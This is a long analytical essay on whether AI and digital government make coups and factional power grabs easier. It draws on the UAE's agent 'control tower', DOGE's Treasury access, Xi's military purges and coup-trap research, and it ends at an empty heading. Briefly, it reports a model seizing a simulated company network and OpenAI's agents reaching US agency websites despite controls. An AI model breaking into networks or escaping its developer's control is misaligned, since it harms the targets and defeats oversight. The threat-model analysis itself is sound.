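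Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister responsible for AI, has described a "control tower" that logs every action of every federal agent, with both people and AI systems auditing the logs. He told Gulf News, in *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*, that the government had ruled out AI for about 30% of services because mistakes there would be too serious. He also called any agent's decision that would affect a person's livelihood a red line. He did not say there who administers the tower or what the fallback would be if it failed. For now the obvious fallback is the federal workforce, but it will become a weaker one if employees stop doing the work themselves. The government is training 80,000 of them to use agents.

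| | Estonia's X-Road | India's Aadhaar | The Emirates' FedAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds administrative rights | Each body for its own data; a central operator for membership | One agency for the whole database | Al Olama named no one |
| What the system logs | Each exchange, with records at both ends | Each identity check, for up to six months | Every action of every agent, in one control tower |
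| Fallback | Servers that can work without the centre for a time; copies in Luxembourg | A second data centre; other documents for many purposes | Al Olama named none; staff can still do the work |

Emirati rulers already command the ministries, so they have little need to seize them. Rivals within the ruling families are a more familiar danger. In June 1987, while the ruler of Sharjah, one of the seven emirates, was abroad, his brother announced that the ruler had abdicated. The rulers of the other emirates restored him within days. Controlling a federal software platform would not have kept the brother in power, because the other ruling families had their own money and forces. But a relative who controlled such a platform today could watch every ministry at once and halt work in any of them.

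### What happened in Ukraine and at the US Treasury?

On 19 December 2024, hackers disabled state registers run by Ukraine's Ministry of Justice, including those for births, marriages, property and companies. Ukraine blamed Russian military intelligence. Notaries could not register property sales, and registry offices went back to paper. A pro-Russian group claimed to have destroyed the backups, but the ministry restored the registers in stages over the following weeks.

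The attack caused a great deal of inconvenience but gave Russia no authority over Ukrainian officials or soldiers, who kept taking orders from Kyiv. Plotters inside a country might gain more from such an outage, since they could use it to justify emergency powers. But a few hours without phones or television could help them much more than weeks without marriage records, because broadcasts and messages helped bring out the crowd that protected lawmakers in Seoul.

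The people who wanted access to the US Treasury's payment system worked for the president. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes almost 90% of federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. In January 2025 David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, resisted giving access to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. The department put him on leave and he retired. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then approved access for two men linked to DOGE.

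The administration described their work as an ordinary review for waste and fraud by Treasury appointees who could read the data but not change it. Democratic state attorneys general and other critics called it an unlawful attempt to gain the power to block payments that Congress had approved. Court papers supported parts of both accounts. The department had mistakenly let one of the men, Marko Elez, edit a payment database for a brief period, but it found no sign that he had changed anything. Officials had also set up a way to hold back some foreign aid payments while the State Department reviewed them.

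On 8 February Judge Paul Engelmayer temporarily barred political appointees from the systems, in a case that 19 states brought in New York. Two weeks later Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered the Treasury to keep DOGE staff out, finding that it had probably acted unlawfully by rushing the change. She relaxed the order that spring, after the department vetted and trained the new staff. In a separate case in Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly refused to block access because the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm. None of these rulings decided whether the administration was trying to take control of spending from Congress.

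The episode shows how an executive takeover could use a payment system without needing AI, though it was not itself a coup, since a lawfully elected president had appointed everyone involved. The department had to remove only one official, Lebryk, to get past a veto point. In the week or so before the first court order, someone with full administrative rights could have stopped payments to any state or agency, and the damage would have taken longer to reverse than to cause.

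### Could AI break into a government's systems?

A plotter who lacks administrative rights might use AI to steal them. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from the public, was the first model in its tests to take over an entire simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

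A national payment system probably has guards, alarms and staff on duty all night, while a small agency's database may have none of these and may resemble the simulation quite closely. So the result is better evidence about a plotter's chances against the small agency than against the payment system. Defenders can use the same kind of tools, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

AI agents have also reached real government systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the websites of two US agencies. That falls far short of changing an agency's records, but OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents under control and still failed to.

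Once staff notice a break-in, they can disconnect the system, restore a copy from the day before and announce that recent orders are false. To keep control, even an intruder with complete access would have to stay hidden or have enough force to stop them. This makes break-ins more useful for confusing opponents on the night of a coup than for governing afterwards. An insider who already holds administrative rights can do more, because colleagues expect that person to make changes.

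### Do democracies build safer systems?

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) expected regime type to be a good guide to whether a digital state is dangerous. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems to see which features enable authoritarian practices, such as punishing dissent or weakening oversight, and whether those features differ between regimes.

| System | Country | Regime type in the study | Use | Status in the study |
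|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety number-plate cameras | United States | Liberal democracy | Policing | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Policing | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | Dismantled |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Electoral democracy | Picking military targets | Reportedly no longer in use |
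| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, in Xinjiang | Closed autocracy | Monitoring residents, mainly Uyghurs | Expanding |
| Sfera | Russia, in Moscow | Electoral autocracy | Paying metro fares by face | Expanding |

The study followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, safeguards and current state. Sania and colleagues drew on sources such as leaked screenshots, procurement notices, audits and interviews.

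These examples do not divide cleanly by type of regime. Police in both the United States and Russia could draw on databases that other bodies had built, and weak rules left room for abuse in both the United Kingdom and Russia. In Israel, the army said that analysts checked each target Lavender suggested. But investigative reports found that some spent only 20 seconds confirming that the person was a man, so the check did very little, even though the system's error rate was about 10%.

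Oversight of centralised and scattered systems failed in different ways. In China and Russia, the executive controlled the systems and few other institutions could stop it. Flock Safety's cameras cover more than 6,000 American cities and belong to many customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, so no one was clearly responsible for misuse. Designs like Estonia's, which spread data among many owners, therefore protect it only if each owner is accountable for what happens to it.

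Sfera is the example most relevant to seizures of power. Moscow introduced it as a convenient way to pay metro fares, yet by 2022 it had helped police detain 141 people over protests. Some former protesters said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest had yet taken place. Because the government already owned the system, it could repurpose it without having to seize it. It did not need a frontier model either. The Chinese platform in Xinjiang collects data with advanced software but applies simple rules to select people for detention.

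The study is weaker evidence about how much harm each regime does. It covers only six systems, which the researchers chose partly because enough information about them existed in English. They also looked for features that enable abuse and left those that prevent it for later work. SlimmeCheck is an example of what this misses. Its developers found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often, and Amsterdam dropped it after a series of audits. It was the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled, and this happened in a liberal democracy. The American and British systems kept expanding, though, so democracy did not guarantee that result.

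### Do audit trails and smaller staffs protect the state?

The usual case for digitisation rests partly on audit trails. An official may be able to take a paper file home without leaving a trace, but opening a record over X-Road creates a log entry at each end of the exchange. A plotter would have to alter both entries, and digital signatures make that hard to hide. Digital records can also let citizens, as well as auditors, check on officials. Estonia's Data Tracker shows citizens which public bodies have looked at their data, so more than a million people can notice and report something odd.

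The system has gaps. Each database owner must build its own connection, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Data Tracker*, and only four major agencies had joined when e-Estonia described the service. X-Road logs message contents by default, but administrators can turn this off on individual servers, according to its security documentation.

In 2025 Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, Ülle Madise, whose office checks that laws and officials respect the constitution, found that agencies had been looking at people's bank data without a proper legal basis. The Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, had obtained about 2,000 full bank statements through the data exchange layer, although the law allowed it only basic account information, according to Via Baltica's *Estonia*. Agencies had sent banks tens of thousands of queries in 14 months. Baltic News'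 *Justice chancellor* reported that many agencies had never asked for access to the new system, because it had copied their permissions from an older one.

The unit suspended its queries, the justice ministry promised an audit and three parliamentary committees planned a joint hearing. It is encouraging that an outside official could find out who had asked for what, but the logs had not stopped anyone for more than a year. Officials had come to treat technical access as legal permission, and they used it because it worked. Police cameras had also recorded the number plates of all passing vehicles for years before parliament gave the practice a legal basis in October 2025, according to the *Report by the Chancellor of Justice of the Republic of Estonia* (2025).

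The usefulness of logs also depends on what people enter in them. American police must enter a reason when they search Flock Safety's database, but Sania and colleagues report that many entries were too vague for auditors to use. An AI agent could log its actions more fully than an officer would, and the Emirates' control tower might produce the most complete record of any government's work. But the people reading that record would work for the government they were checking, so it could expose a corrupt clerk or a disloyal minister but would do little against whoever ran the tower.

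The other argument for digitisation is that it leaves plotters fewer officials to corrupt. Suppose a ministry employs 1,000 officials, and plotters have a 1% chance of bribing each of them. They can expect to win over about ten, each of whom handles a few files. If five engineers run the same ministry's software, plotters have only a 5% chance of bribing at least one, but that engineer could reach everything, so corruption becomes rarer but much more serious. If every important change needed approval from two engineers, the chance that plotters could bribe enough of them would fall to about one in 1,000.

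Rulers may also come to depend on those few engineers. A post on the newsletter Hegemon, summarising an article its author wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. They could delay a warning or hide a threat, and a ruler without technical knowledge might never notice. The argument seems strongest for governments with few qualified people, since a government with many could have some of them check the others. Where foreign companies supply the systems, some of those engineers may answer to another government. Albania's AI "minister", Diella, runs on OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud, according to Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*.

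Al Olama compared the Emirates' planned permissions for agents to the way banks have one person enter a transaction and another approve it. This guards against dishonest staff because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest together. In government, the check fails if a minister can dismiss both officials, because he can order them to approve the change. A second approval protects the state against its own leaders only if it comes from someone they do not control, such as a court or a parliamentary auditor. Estonia's parliament appoints the Chancellor of Justice for seven years, on the president's proposal, so the ministers whose agencies she was investigating could not dismiss her. The Emirates' national audit body, by contrast, reports to the president.

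## Could one faction in a single-party state use AI against the others?

In a single-party state, auditors, judges and generals all ultimately answer to the party, so a leader's colleagues are best placed to stop him. AI could help him watch them and govern without them, but it could also help one of them remove him.

### Most dictators fall to their own side

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) counts how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left under the regime's own rules. Insiders such as ministers and army officers overthrew 205 of the remaining 303, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth. The count omits the recent handovers in China by Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, which followed the party's own procedures.

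Ruling parties hold power longer than other autocrats. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz classified 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy and promotions. Party regimes lasted about 25 years on average, regimes run by one person about a decade, and military regimes less than that.

Geddes had earlier traced the difference to how each group handles its quarrels. Officers care most about keeping the army united, so a junta that splits over policy often gives up power and returns to the barracks. A personal ruler's circle has little to hold it together once he dies or runs out of money. In a ruling party, a faction that loses an argument is still better off staying, since its members keep their posts and may win next time. Part of the gap may also exist because the Chinese and Vietnamese parties fought long wars and built their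 own armies before they governed, so they began with officers who owed their careers to the party.

### How allies restrain a leader

In Svolik's account of these struggles, a dictator takes power with the help of army commanders and party bosses and promises them a share of it. Once in office, he can enlarge his own share by giving friends the key posts, building up his bodyguard or diverting money. No court will enforce his promise, so his allies' only remedy is to threaten to overthrow him. The threat works if they have a good chance of winning and can see what he is doing.

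Allies seldom see everything a leader does, so they may revolt against one who has kept his word or tolerate one who has broken it. A leader can exploit their doubt by moving in small steps, each of which makes a later revolt less likely to succeed. Eventually the allies could not remove him even if they had proof that he had broken his word. Svolik calls such a leader an "established autocrat" and one whom the allies can still remove a "contested autocrat".

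A calculation much simpler than Svolik's model shows how the two conditions interact. Let *p* be the chance that a revolt succeeds and *s* the allies' confidence that the leader is breaking the bargain. The allies lose *L* if a revolt fails, *C* if they let him get away with breaking the bargain, and nothing if a revolt succeeds. They should revolt if (1 − *p*) × *L* is less than *s* × *C*. If *L* is three times *C*, allies who are certain he is breaking the bargain need a better than 67% chance of winning, and allies who are only half sure need better than 83%. The leader can therefore protect himself by pushing their chance of winning below 67%, however sure they are, or by keeping them in doubt.

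Party institutions work against both tactics. If a politburo meets regularly and a rule limits the leader's terms, everyone sees a breach at once and knows that the others have seen it too. In a book published in November 2012, the month Xi Jinping became party leader, Svolik treated contemporary China as a case where leadership changes had become regular. Xi abolished the presidential term limit in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022. Both steps were public, so his colleagues knew about them and either approved or no longer believed they could stop him.

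### What AI would add to the leader's side

AI monitoring would mainly make a plot by the ruler's allies less likely to succeed. Plotters have to sound one another out, and every conversation risks exposure. Rulers have traditionally relied on informants, who have interests of their own and may be part of the plot. Software could instead compare officials' movements, spending and meetings, and flag two commanders who had begun to meet for no obvious reason. Even if it caught few plots, fear of being detected could stop officers from approaching one another.

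AI could also keep the allies in doubt. When a leader learns about the provinces from a ministry's reports, the minister knows what he has been told. If the leader relied instead on a system that only his own office could query, his colleagues would know less about what he knew and what he was planning. This is an inference from Svolik's model. If every member of the politburo could query the same system and see the leader's own queries, AI would instead make it easier for them to check that he was keeping the bargain.

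Replacing subordinates with AI would weaken the allies more, because their leverage comes from doing things the leader needs. In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier connected this to an old problem of autocracy. Capable subordinates are dangerous to rulers, since the generals who win wars are also the ones best placed to stage a coup. Rulers have therefore often preferred loyal but less capable people, and their states have been governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and Schneier argue that AI appears to offer a way out, by watching capable people more closely or by doing their work.

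Some regimes already see the appeal of replacing people with AI. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russian state television, walked on to the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state broadcaster RT, has since said that some of RT's presenters are AI-generated, and noted with approval that the police won't be searching their homes. Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

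Generals are a greater threat to a dictator than presenters or clerks, but AI might weaken their position without replacing them. If AI planning tools made a mediocre general adequate, a leader would lose much less by dismissing a brilliant one, and he could purge his generals more often. That could happen long before machines can fight without soldiers.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from factors such as health and experience. Leaders tended to liberalise when the greater danger came from the masses and to tighten their rule when it came from the elite. On that pattern, leaders who fear their colleagues have reason to use AI, which would give them better means of tightening their rule.

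The leader's colleagues may move against him before he finishes automating the state. Forethought points out that after a coup, AI could replace even the people who had supported it, so an ally who helps the leader automate the state is helping to make himself dispensable. Similarly, purges have sometimes provoked coups because elites who expected to lose the power to resist acted while they still had it. A leader could therefore be in more danger while he is installing such systems than before or after.

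### The system that caught 8,700 officials

China has tried automated monitoring of its own officials. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the party's disciplinary bodies to develop a system called Zero Trust, which compared records in more than 150 government databases to find embezzlement, nepotism and other abuses. It could find, for example, a house in a relative's name that did not match an official's salary. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that the system had caught more than 8,700 officials since 2012, although it covered only about 1% of the country's area. Most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment.

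Some local governments that used the software began to switch it off under pressure from the officials it monitored. Gunitsky and Schneier think it worked too well. The numbers came from people connected with the project, and the software could not show how it reached its conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the accusations were sound.

The retreat from Zero Trust shows that monitoring also depends on cooperation, because local governments had to hand over their data and act on the results. It is weaker evidence about a struggle among top leaders. Zero Trust covered minor officials in scattered counties, and Beijing could have insisted on keeping it if catching them had mattered enough. A leader who wanted to watch 300 powerful people would need fewer databases and could ignore their complaints.

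Widespread corruption also makes an AI system that detects it useful to a faction. If half of all senior officials have something to hide, a leader who can detect it can choose whom to prosecute, although this does not show him who is plotting. Officials who know he has their records have a strong reason to stay on his side.

### Xi and his generals

China's People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party rather than the state. The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, but the two share members and a chairman, Xi, so they act as one body. Political commissars share command with military officers, and the chairman responsibility system gives Xi the final say.

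Xi has used that position to remove most of the people who might have restrained him. The Washington think tank CSIS (2026) lists more than 100 senior officers who have been purged by the party or have disappeared from view since 2022. Of the 47 officers in its database who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank later, 41 were on the list by 20 February 2026. Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* compares 101 of the listed officers with the army's roughly 176 top posts, though some posts lost more than one holder.

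The purge also reached Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer in the armed forces, whom observers had considered Xi's closest military ally. He had known Xi since childhood, and their fathers had fought together. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced that Zhang and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff, were under investigation. The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026) reports that they were the last generals on the commission with combat experience, and that the army's newspaper accused them of having "seriously trampled upon and undermined" the chairman responsibility system.

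In September the party expelled both. The official statement, quoted in LB.ua's *Колишніх топ-генералів Китаю виключили з партії* (2026), accused them of forming cliques, being disloyal and taking enormous bribes. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the Politburo approved the Central Military Commission's reports on the two men. By then the commission had only two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, the general in charge of military discipline.

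Zhang Shengmin then joined the Politburo on 29 October, becoming its only soldier. Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that he was the first person to join outside a party congress since 1994, and that only 162 of the 205 full members of the Central Committee attended the meeting. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) cites the analyst Neil Thomas, who put attendance at 74%, the lowest since Mao's time. His figure seems to include the alternate members, who cannot vote.

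The purges could reflect either Xi's strength or his insecurity. He removed the army's top general without visible resistance, which makes him look like an established autocrat. But a secure leader should not need to keep purging men he chose himself, and the charge of forming cliques suggests that he feared them. The evidence cannot settle the matter because the party publishes only its own accusations, and corruption is both common in the army and a convenient charge. Nobody has shown that any of these generals was planning a coup.

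Whichever reading is right, Xi weakened his allies through the old methods of investigation, confession and appointment. AI could make such purges less damaging to the army. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* says the purges raise serious questions about the army's readiness, and CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many senior posts in August. Good planning software might make up for some of the lost experience, though there is no public evidence that Xi is counting on it.

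### Who would run the monitoring system?

A leader who uses software to watch his colleagues depends on whoever operates it. In China, several bodies each run part of the surveillance system. Their formal powers are public, but what each could do in a leadership struggle is an inference.

| Body | Answers to | What it controls | Possible use by a faction (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | A party commission that Xi chairs | Rules for online platforms and AI services | Hiding or spreading news during a crisis |
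| Ministry of Public Security | The government and the party's political and legal commission | Police cameras and identity records | Tracking rivals and their staff |
| Ministry of State Security | The same | Counter-intelligence | Intercepting messages, accusing rivals of spying |
| Central Commission for Discipline Inspection | The Central Committee | Investigations of party members | Choosing whom to prosecute |
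| Military discipline commission | The Central Military Commission | Investigations of officers | Removing commanders before a move |

According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), China's Cyberspace Administration has required major platforms since March 2022 to register algorithms that could influence public opinion and to report changes to them. A faction that controlled the agency would know which settings determine what hundreds of millions of people see, but it would still need officials to order changes and engineers to make them.

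Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, came close to using such a system against the leadership. His police chief, Wang Lijun, built up a large surveillance operation in the city. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing people with party ties, that the operation had tapped a call between President Hu Jintao and a visiting anti-corruption official. The official case against Bo did not mention the tap, but a court convicted Wang of illegal surveillance, among other crimes. Wang ended up doing more harm to Bo than to Hu. After the two men fell out, Wang fled to a US consulate in February 2012 with evidence that Bo's wife had murdered a British businessman, and Bo's career ended within weeks.

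Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev survived one attempt to remove him but lost office in a second, when his own security service sided with his rivals. In June 1957 a majority of the party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, voted to remove him. He insisted that the larger Central Committee decide, the army flew members to Moscow, and they kept him in office. In 1964 Leonid Brezhnev and his allies first won the support of the head of the KGB, Vladimir Semichastny. A former bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son about the plot, but Khrushchev did little about it. When Khrushchev returned from holiday in October, Semichastny met him at the airport, and the Presidium removed him without violence.

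The people guarding a leader can also decide what happens after his death. On 6 October 1976, four weeks after Mao died, the guard unit under Wang Dongxing, who had protected Mao for decades, arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies. Most senior leaders feared the four. The arrests took an evening, and the army's leaders had agreed to them in advance.

A security chief with an AI system might need fewer people than KGB chairman Vladimir Semichastny did in the 1964 plot against Khrushchev. The chief could suppress an alert about his own meetings, or produce a false one about a loyal general so that the leader dismissed him. Khrushchev was warned by someone outside the KGB. A leader who had replaced his informants with one AI system would have fewer ways to learn that its reports were false.

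Engineers could do some of this without a security chief, as Gunitsky and Schneier warn. Russia's government seems to know how much it needs its engineers. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages, and it later exempted many from mobilisation. But engineers have rarely led a faction, and Singh argues that officers in a coup join the side they expect to win. A group that could cut off the ruler's information for a night would still need someone the army would obey.

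A leader can defend himself by giving rival agencies separate AI systems and letting each agency watch the others, much as autocrats have long divided their armed forces. But this leaves him with worse information, because a plot involving the army, the police and a province might appear in each system as only an odd meeting. Putting all the data on one platform would make the plot easier to detect, but it would also put the platform's operator in the best position to organise one. Better AI would not remove this trade-off, since it makes an integrated system more useful to both the leader and a disloyal operator.

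### Vietnam's police minister

Vietnam has gone further than China in letting the man who ran the investigations become its top leader. To Lam was minister of public security from 2016, while the party's general secretary, Nguyen Phu Trong, led a sweeping anti-corruption campaign. Between January 2023 and April 2024 the campaign forced out two presidents and the chairman of the National Assembly. Lam's investigators had gathered much of the evidence in the related cases. He became president in May 2024 and general secretary in August, after Trong's death, and he kept the party post at the congress of January 2026.

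Lam rose through votes in party bodies, not through a coup, and none of this needed AI. But he ran the ministry that held the files, and each rival's fall cleared his path further. Vietnam had for decades divided its top offices among several leaders so that no one dominated, and control of investigations proved an effective way around that arrangement.

The ministry has since gained more data. It already ran the national population database, and in 2025 it took over responsibility for cybersecurity, a mobile phone operator and a new national data centre. If it adds AI that can search all this data, its next minister will be able to learn more about his colleagues than Lam could. The army remains a counterweight, with its own intelligence service and companies, and one of its generals took over the presidency from Lam in October 2024.

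China responded differently to its experience with its own security chiefs, by lowering the rank of the post. Zhou Yongkang oversaw the police, the courts and the intelligence services until 2012 and sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. After he retired, the holder of his post no longer had a seat there, and in 2015 a court sentenced Zhou to life in prison. The lower rank makes it harder for a security chief to rise as Lam did, but it does little to stop him from siding with someone who already has the rank, as Semichastny did.

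### Does digital repression keep regimes in power?

The best-known earlier findings suggest that digital repression helps autocracies limit protest. Frantz, Wright and the analyst Andrea Kendall-Taylor reported in 2020 that, between 2000 and 2017, autocracies that relied more on tools such as online censorship and surveillance faced fewer protests and were less likely to face large, lasting ones. These regimes also tortured and killed more of their opponents, so the technology seems to have supplemented violence rather than replaced it. Regimes that could afford better surveillance may also have been stronger in other ways, so it is hard to say how much the technology contributed.

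In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and his co-authors found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest in their area. They used the weather to separate the effect of these purchases on protests from other causes. Fine weather normally makes protests more likely, but it did so less in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts went on to produce more new software, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

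Both studies are about popular protest, and neither measured whether surveillance protects a leader from his politburo. Most dictators have fallen to insiders, although that share has shrunk as coups have become rarer. Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues found that protests unseated ten of the 44 autocracies that fell between 2000 and 2017.

More recent work emphasizes the technology's limits. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested AI censorship with Chinese data. Frightened people hide their opinions, so AI in a repressive state has less to learn from. The study found that AI censored less accurately where earlier repression had been heavier, that accuracy fell further in a crisis, and that more data did not easily solve the problem.

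Anastasopoulos and Lian add that dissidents are hard to find by prediction because they are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then ignore the alerts or harass thousands of those people, which Anastasopoulos and Lian think leads to a cycle of tightening and suddenly loosening control. China's Covid controls followed this pattern in 2022, when years of arbitrary restrictions ended in nationwide protests and Beijing dropped most of the rules within weeks.

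This arithmetic protects a leader's colleagues much less than it protects the public. The Central Committee has about 370 full and alternate members. If four of them were plotting, a system with the same accuracy would flag all four and about four innocent people. Investigators could examine all eight by hand, and a ruthless leader might dismiss them all. However, the system may not be this accurate in practice, because it would have very few politburo plots to learn from and senior officials know how to avoid being recorded.

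Local officials can also use a system for their own ends, as in Henan province in 2022. When depositors who had lost access to their savings in rural banks planned to protest, officials changed their Covid health codes to red, which stopped them from travelling. Investigators later found that this had happened to 1,317 people, and they punished five officials. The officials needed permission to change the records but no special skill. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the case to show how such abuse erodes trust in the system. The case also shows that Beijing did not control every use of a tool it had promoted.

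Surveillance does hinder a regime's opponents. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that dissidents now find it much more difficult to organise anonymously. But someone still has to act on what the cameras record. The abstract of Jie (Jason) Lian's "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem", in the *Journal of Democracy*, warns that a regime's enforcers "can shirk, defect, or disobey". A faction using AI against its rivals would face the same problem.

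### Fragile first, then harder?

The political scientist Ian Bremmer predicts that AI will affect stability in two stages. Two decades ago he drew a J-shaped curve relating a country's openness to its stability. On his curve, closed autocracies are fairly stable, mature democracies are more so, and countries in between are most likely to break down. In a 2025 column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Can democracy survive AI?*, he predicts that AI will at first make both very closed and very open societies more fragile. As the technology improves and control of the best models consolidates, AI could then entrench autocracies and wear down democracies. He thinks open-source AI could prevent this if it became dominant.

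The column gives no data or dates for the sequence, so it is best read as a conjecture about mechanisms. The early fragility is plausible for single-party states, partly for a reason Bremmer does not give. In a struggle within the elite, allies who see that they are losing leverage may strike before the leader's new systems are complete. Those systems will also be least reliable while several agencies are still competing to run them.

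Bremmer's prediction of a later hardening is more doubtful, because he treats the leader and the regime as one. AI might well make Xi harder to remove. But Geddes and her colleagues found that party regimes have lasted longer than personal ones, and AI that let a leader ignore his party could turn a party regime into a personal one. The factions would lose their reason to stay in the party and wait their turn. Bremmer's prediction could then hold while the ruler lived and fail when he died.

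A single-party state that had automated its monitoring and security would face its hardest test when its leader died. After Mao's death in 1976, the winning faction needed the guard unit and the consent of the army. If one man had controlled the monitoring and security systems, the winners might need only the power to change the systems' instructions, and no one else would be sure who had that power. Xi is 73 and has named no successor. Observers expect him to seek another term at the next party congress, due in the second half of 2027.

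## Why do coups recur in fragile states, and what would AI add?

Single-party states often go decades without a coup attempt, but Niger has had five successful coups since independence in 1960, and soldiers attempted another on 29 August 2026. They attacked the presidential palace in Niamey, the capital, and state television went off air for just over an hour. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) cites a diplomat who said that the presidential guard retook the city's air base with Russian help. Three years earlier, the same guard overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, took his place.

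Tchiani said in 2023 that Bazoum was failing to stop jihadist insurgents. Since then the insurgents have attacked Niamey itself, including its airport, and casualties approached 2,000 in 2025. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that military rule and a long insurgency reinforce each other. Senior officers take power and promise security. When the war goes badly, junior officers and frontline soldiers suffer the losses but have little say in how to fight it, and some turn on the junta. In 2025 soldiers at Termit mutinied over shortages and poor conditions and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. Ben Hammou sees similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso. He wrote within days of the August attempt, when the involvement of junior officers was still only alleged.

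### The coup trap

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) covers 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Poor countries could have more coups because poverty causes coups or because coups damage economies, so Londregan and Poole estimated both effects together. They found that poverty made a coup much more likely and that one coup raised the chance of another. They found little evidence that coups slowed growth.

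A country can be trapped in a cycle of coups without getting any poorer, because each coup leaves it less stable. Some later economists have found that coups do slow growth, especially when other countries respond with sanctions. If they are right, each coup also deepens the poverty that makes the next one more likely.

The Globalist describes a classic study, almost certainly this one, as finding that each doubling of income per person cut the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. Going from $500 to $8,000 takes four doublings, which would cut the risk to about an eighth of its starting level at the lower rate and to less than a hundredth at the higher rate.

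Later studies found a weaker link with income. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2005) examined African plots, failed attempts and successful coups from 1960 to 2001. The average country faced a 10.4% chance of a plot each year. Doubling its income cut that risk by about 14%, while doubling the time since the last plot cut it by about 63%. When the analysis was repeated with yearly data, which discards some detail, only the time since the last plot clearly mattered. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, a study of autocracies, also found that income level had a weak effect, but that a recession in the previous year raised the chance of a coup attempt by 47%.

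Collier and Hoeffler found that income mattered more once a plot had begun. In poorer countries a plot was more likely to lead to an attempt, and an attempt was more likely to succeed. They suggest that poor states are often too weak to stop plotters. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and governments may have invented some of the plots, since only they could report the ones they had foiled.

The same weaknesses could cause both a country's first coup and its second, so a second coup does not prove that the first one caused it. In *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, Belkin and Schofer (2003) scored 167 states between 1960 and 2000 on the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the political system, and whether a coup had succeeded in the past ten years. The lowest-risk quarter of cases had one coup or attempt for every 195 years of government, compared with one every seven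 years in the highest-risk quarter. When Belkin and Schofer added this score to a statistical model that included the number of recent coups, that number no longer had a significant effect.

This suggests that lasting weakness may explain much of the trap, but the test does not fully separate weakness from the effects of past coups, because the score already includes recent ones. If each coup makes the next more likely, one extra coup that succeeded with the help of AI could destabilise a country for years. It would do less long-term damage if lasting weakness explains the pattern.

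Coups probably recur partly because each one makes another more likely. Collier and Hoeffler argue that a government that took power by force has trouble explaining why nobody else should. Belkin and Schofer add that coups weaken the courts and legislatures that could resist the next one. The doctoral thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* found that leaders installed by coups spent less time in office than leaders who had unlawfully extended their own rule.

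Other causes of repeated coups predate the first coup. According to the Africa Center, a US Defense Department institution, coup attempts were four times as likely in African countries whose early leaders had built their armies along ethnic lines. The risk also rose sharply when an election brought in a leader from outside the army's ethnic group.

### How have countries escaped?

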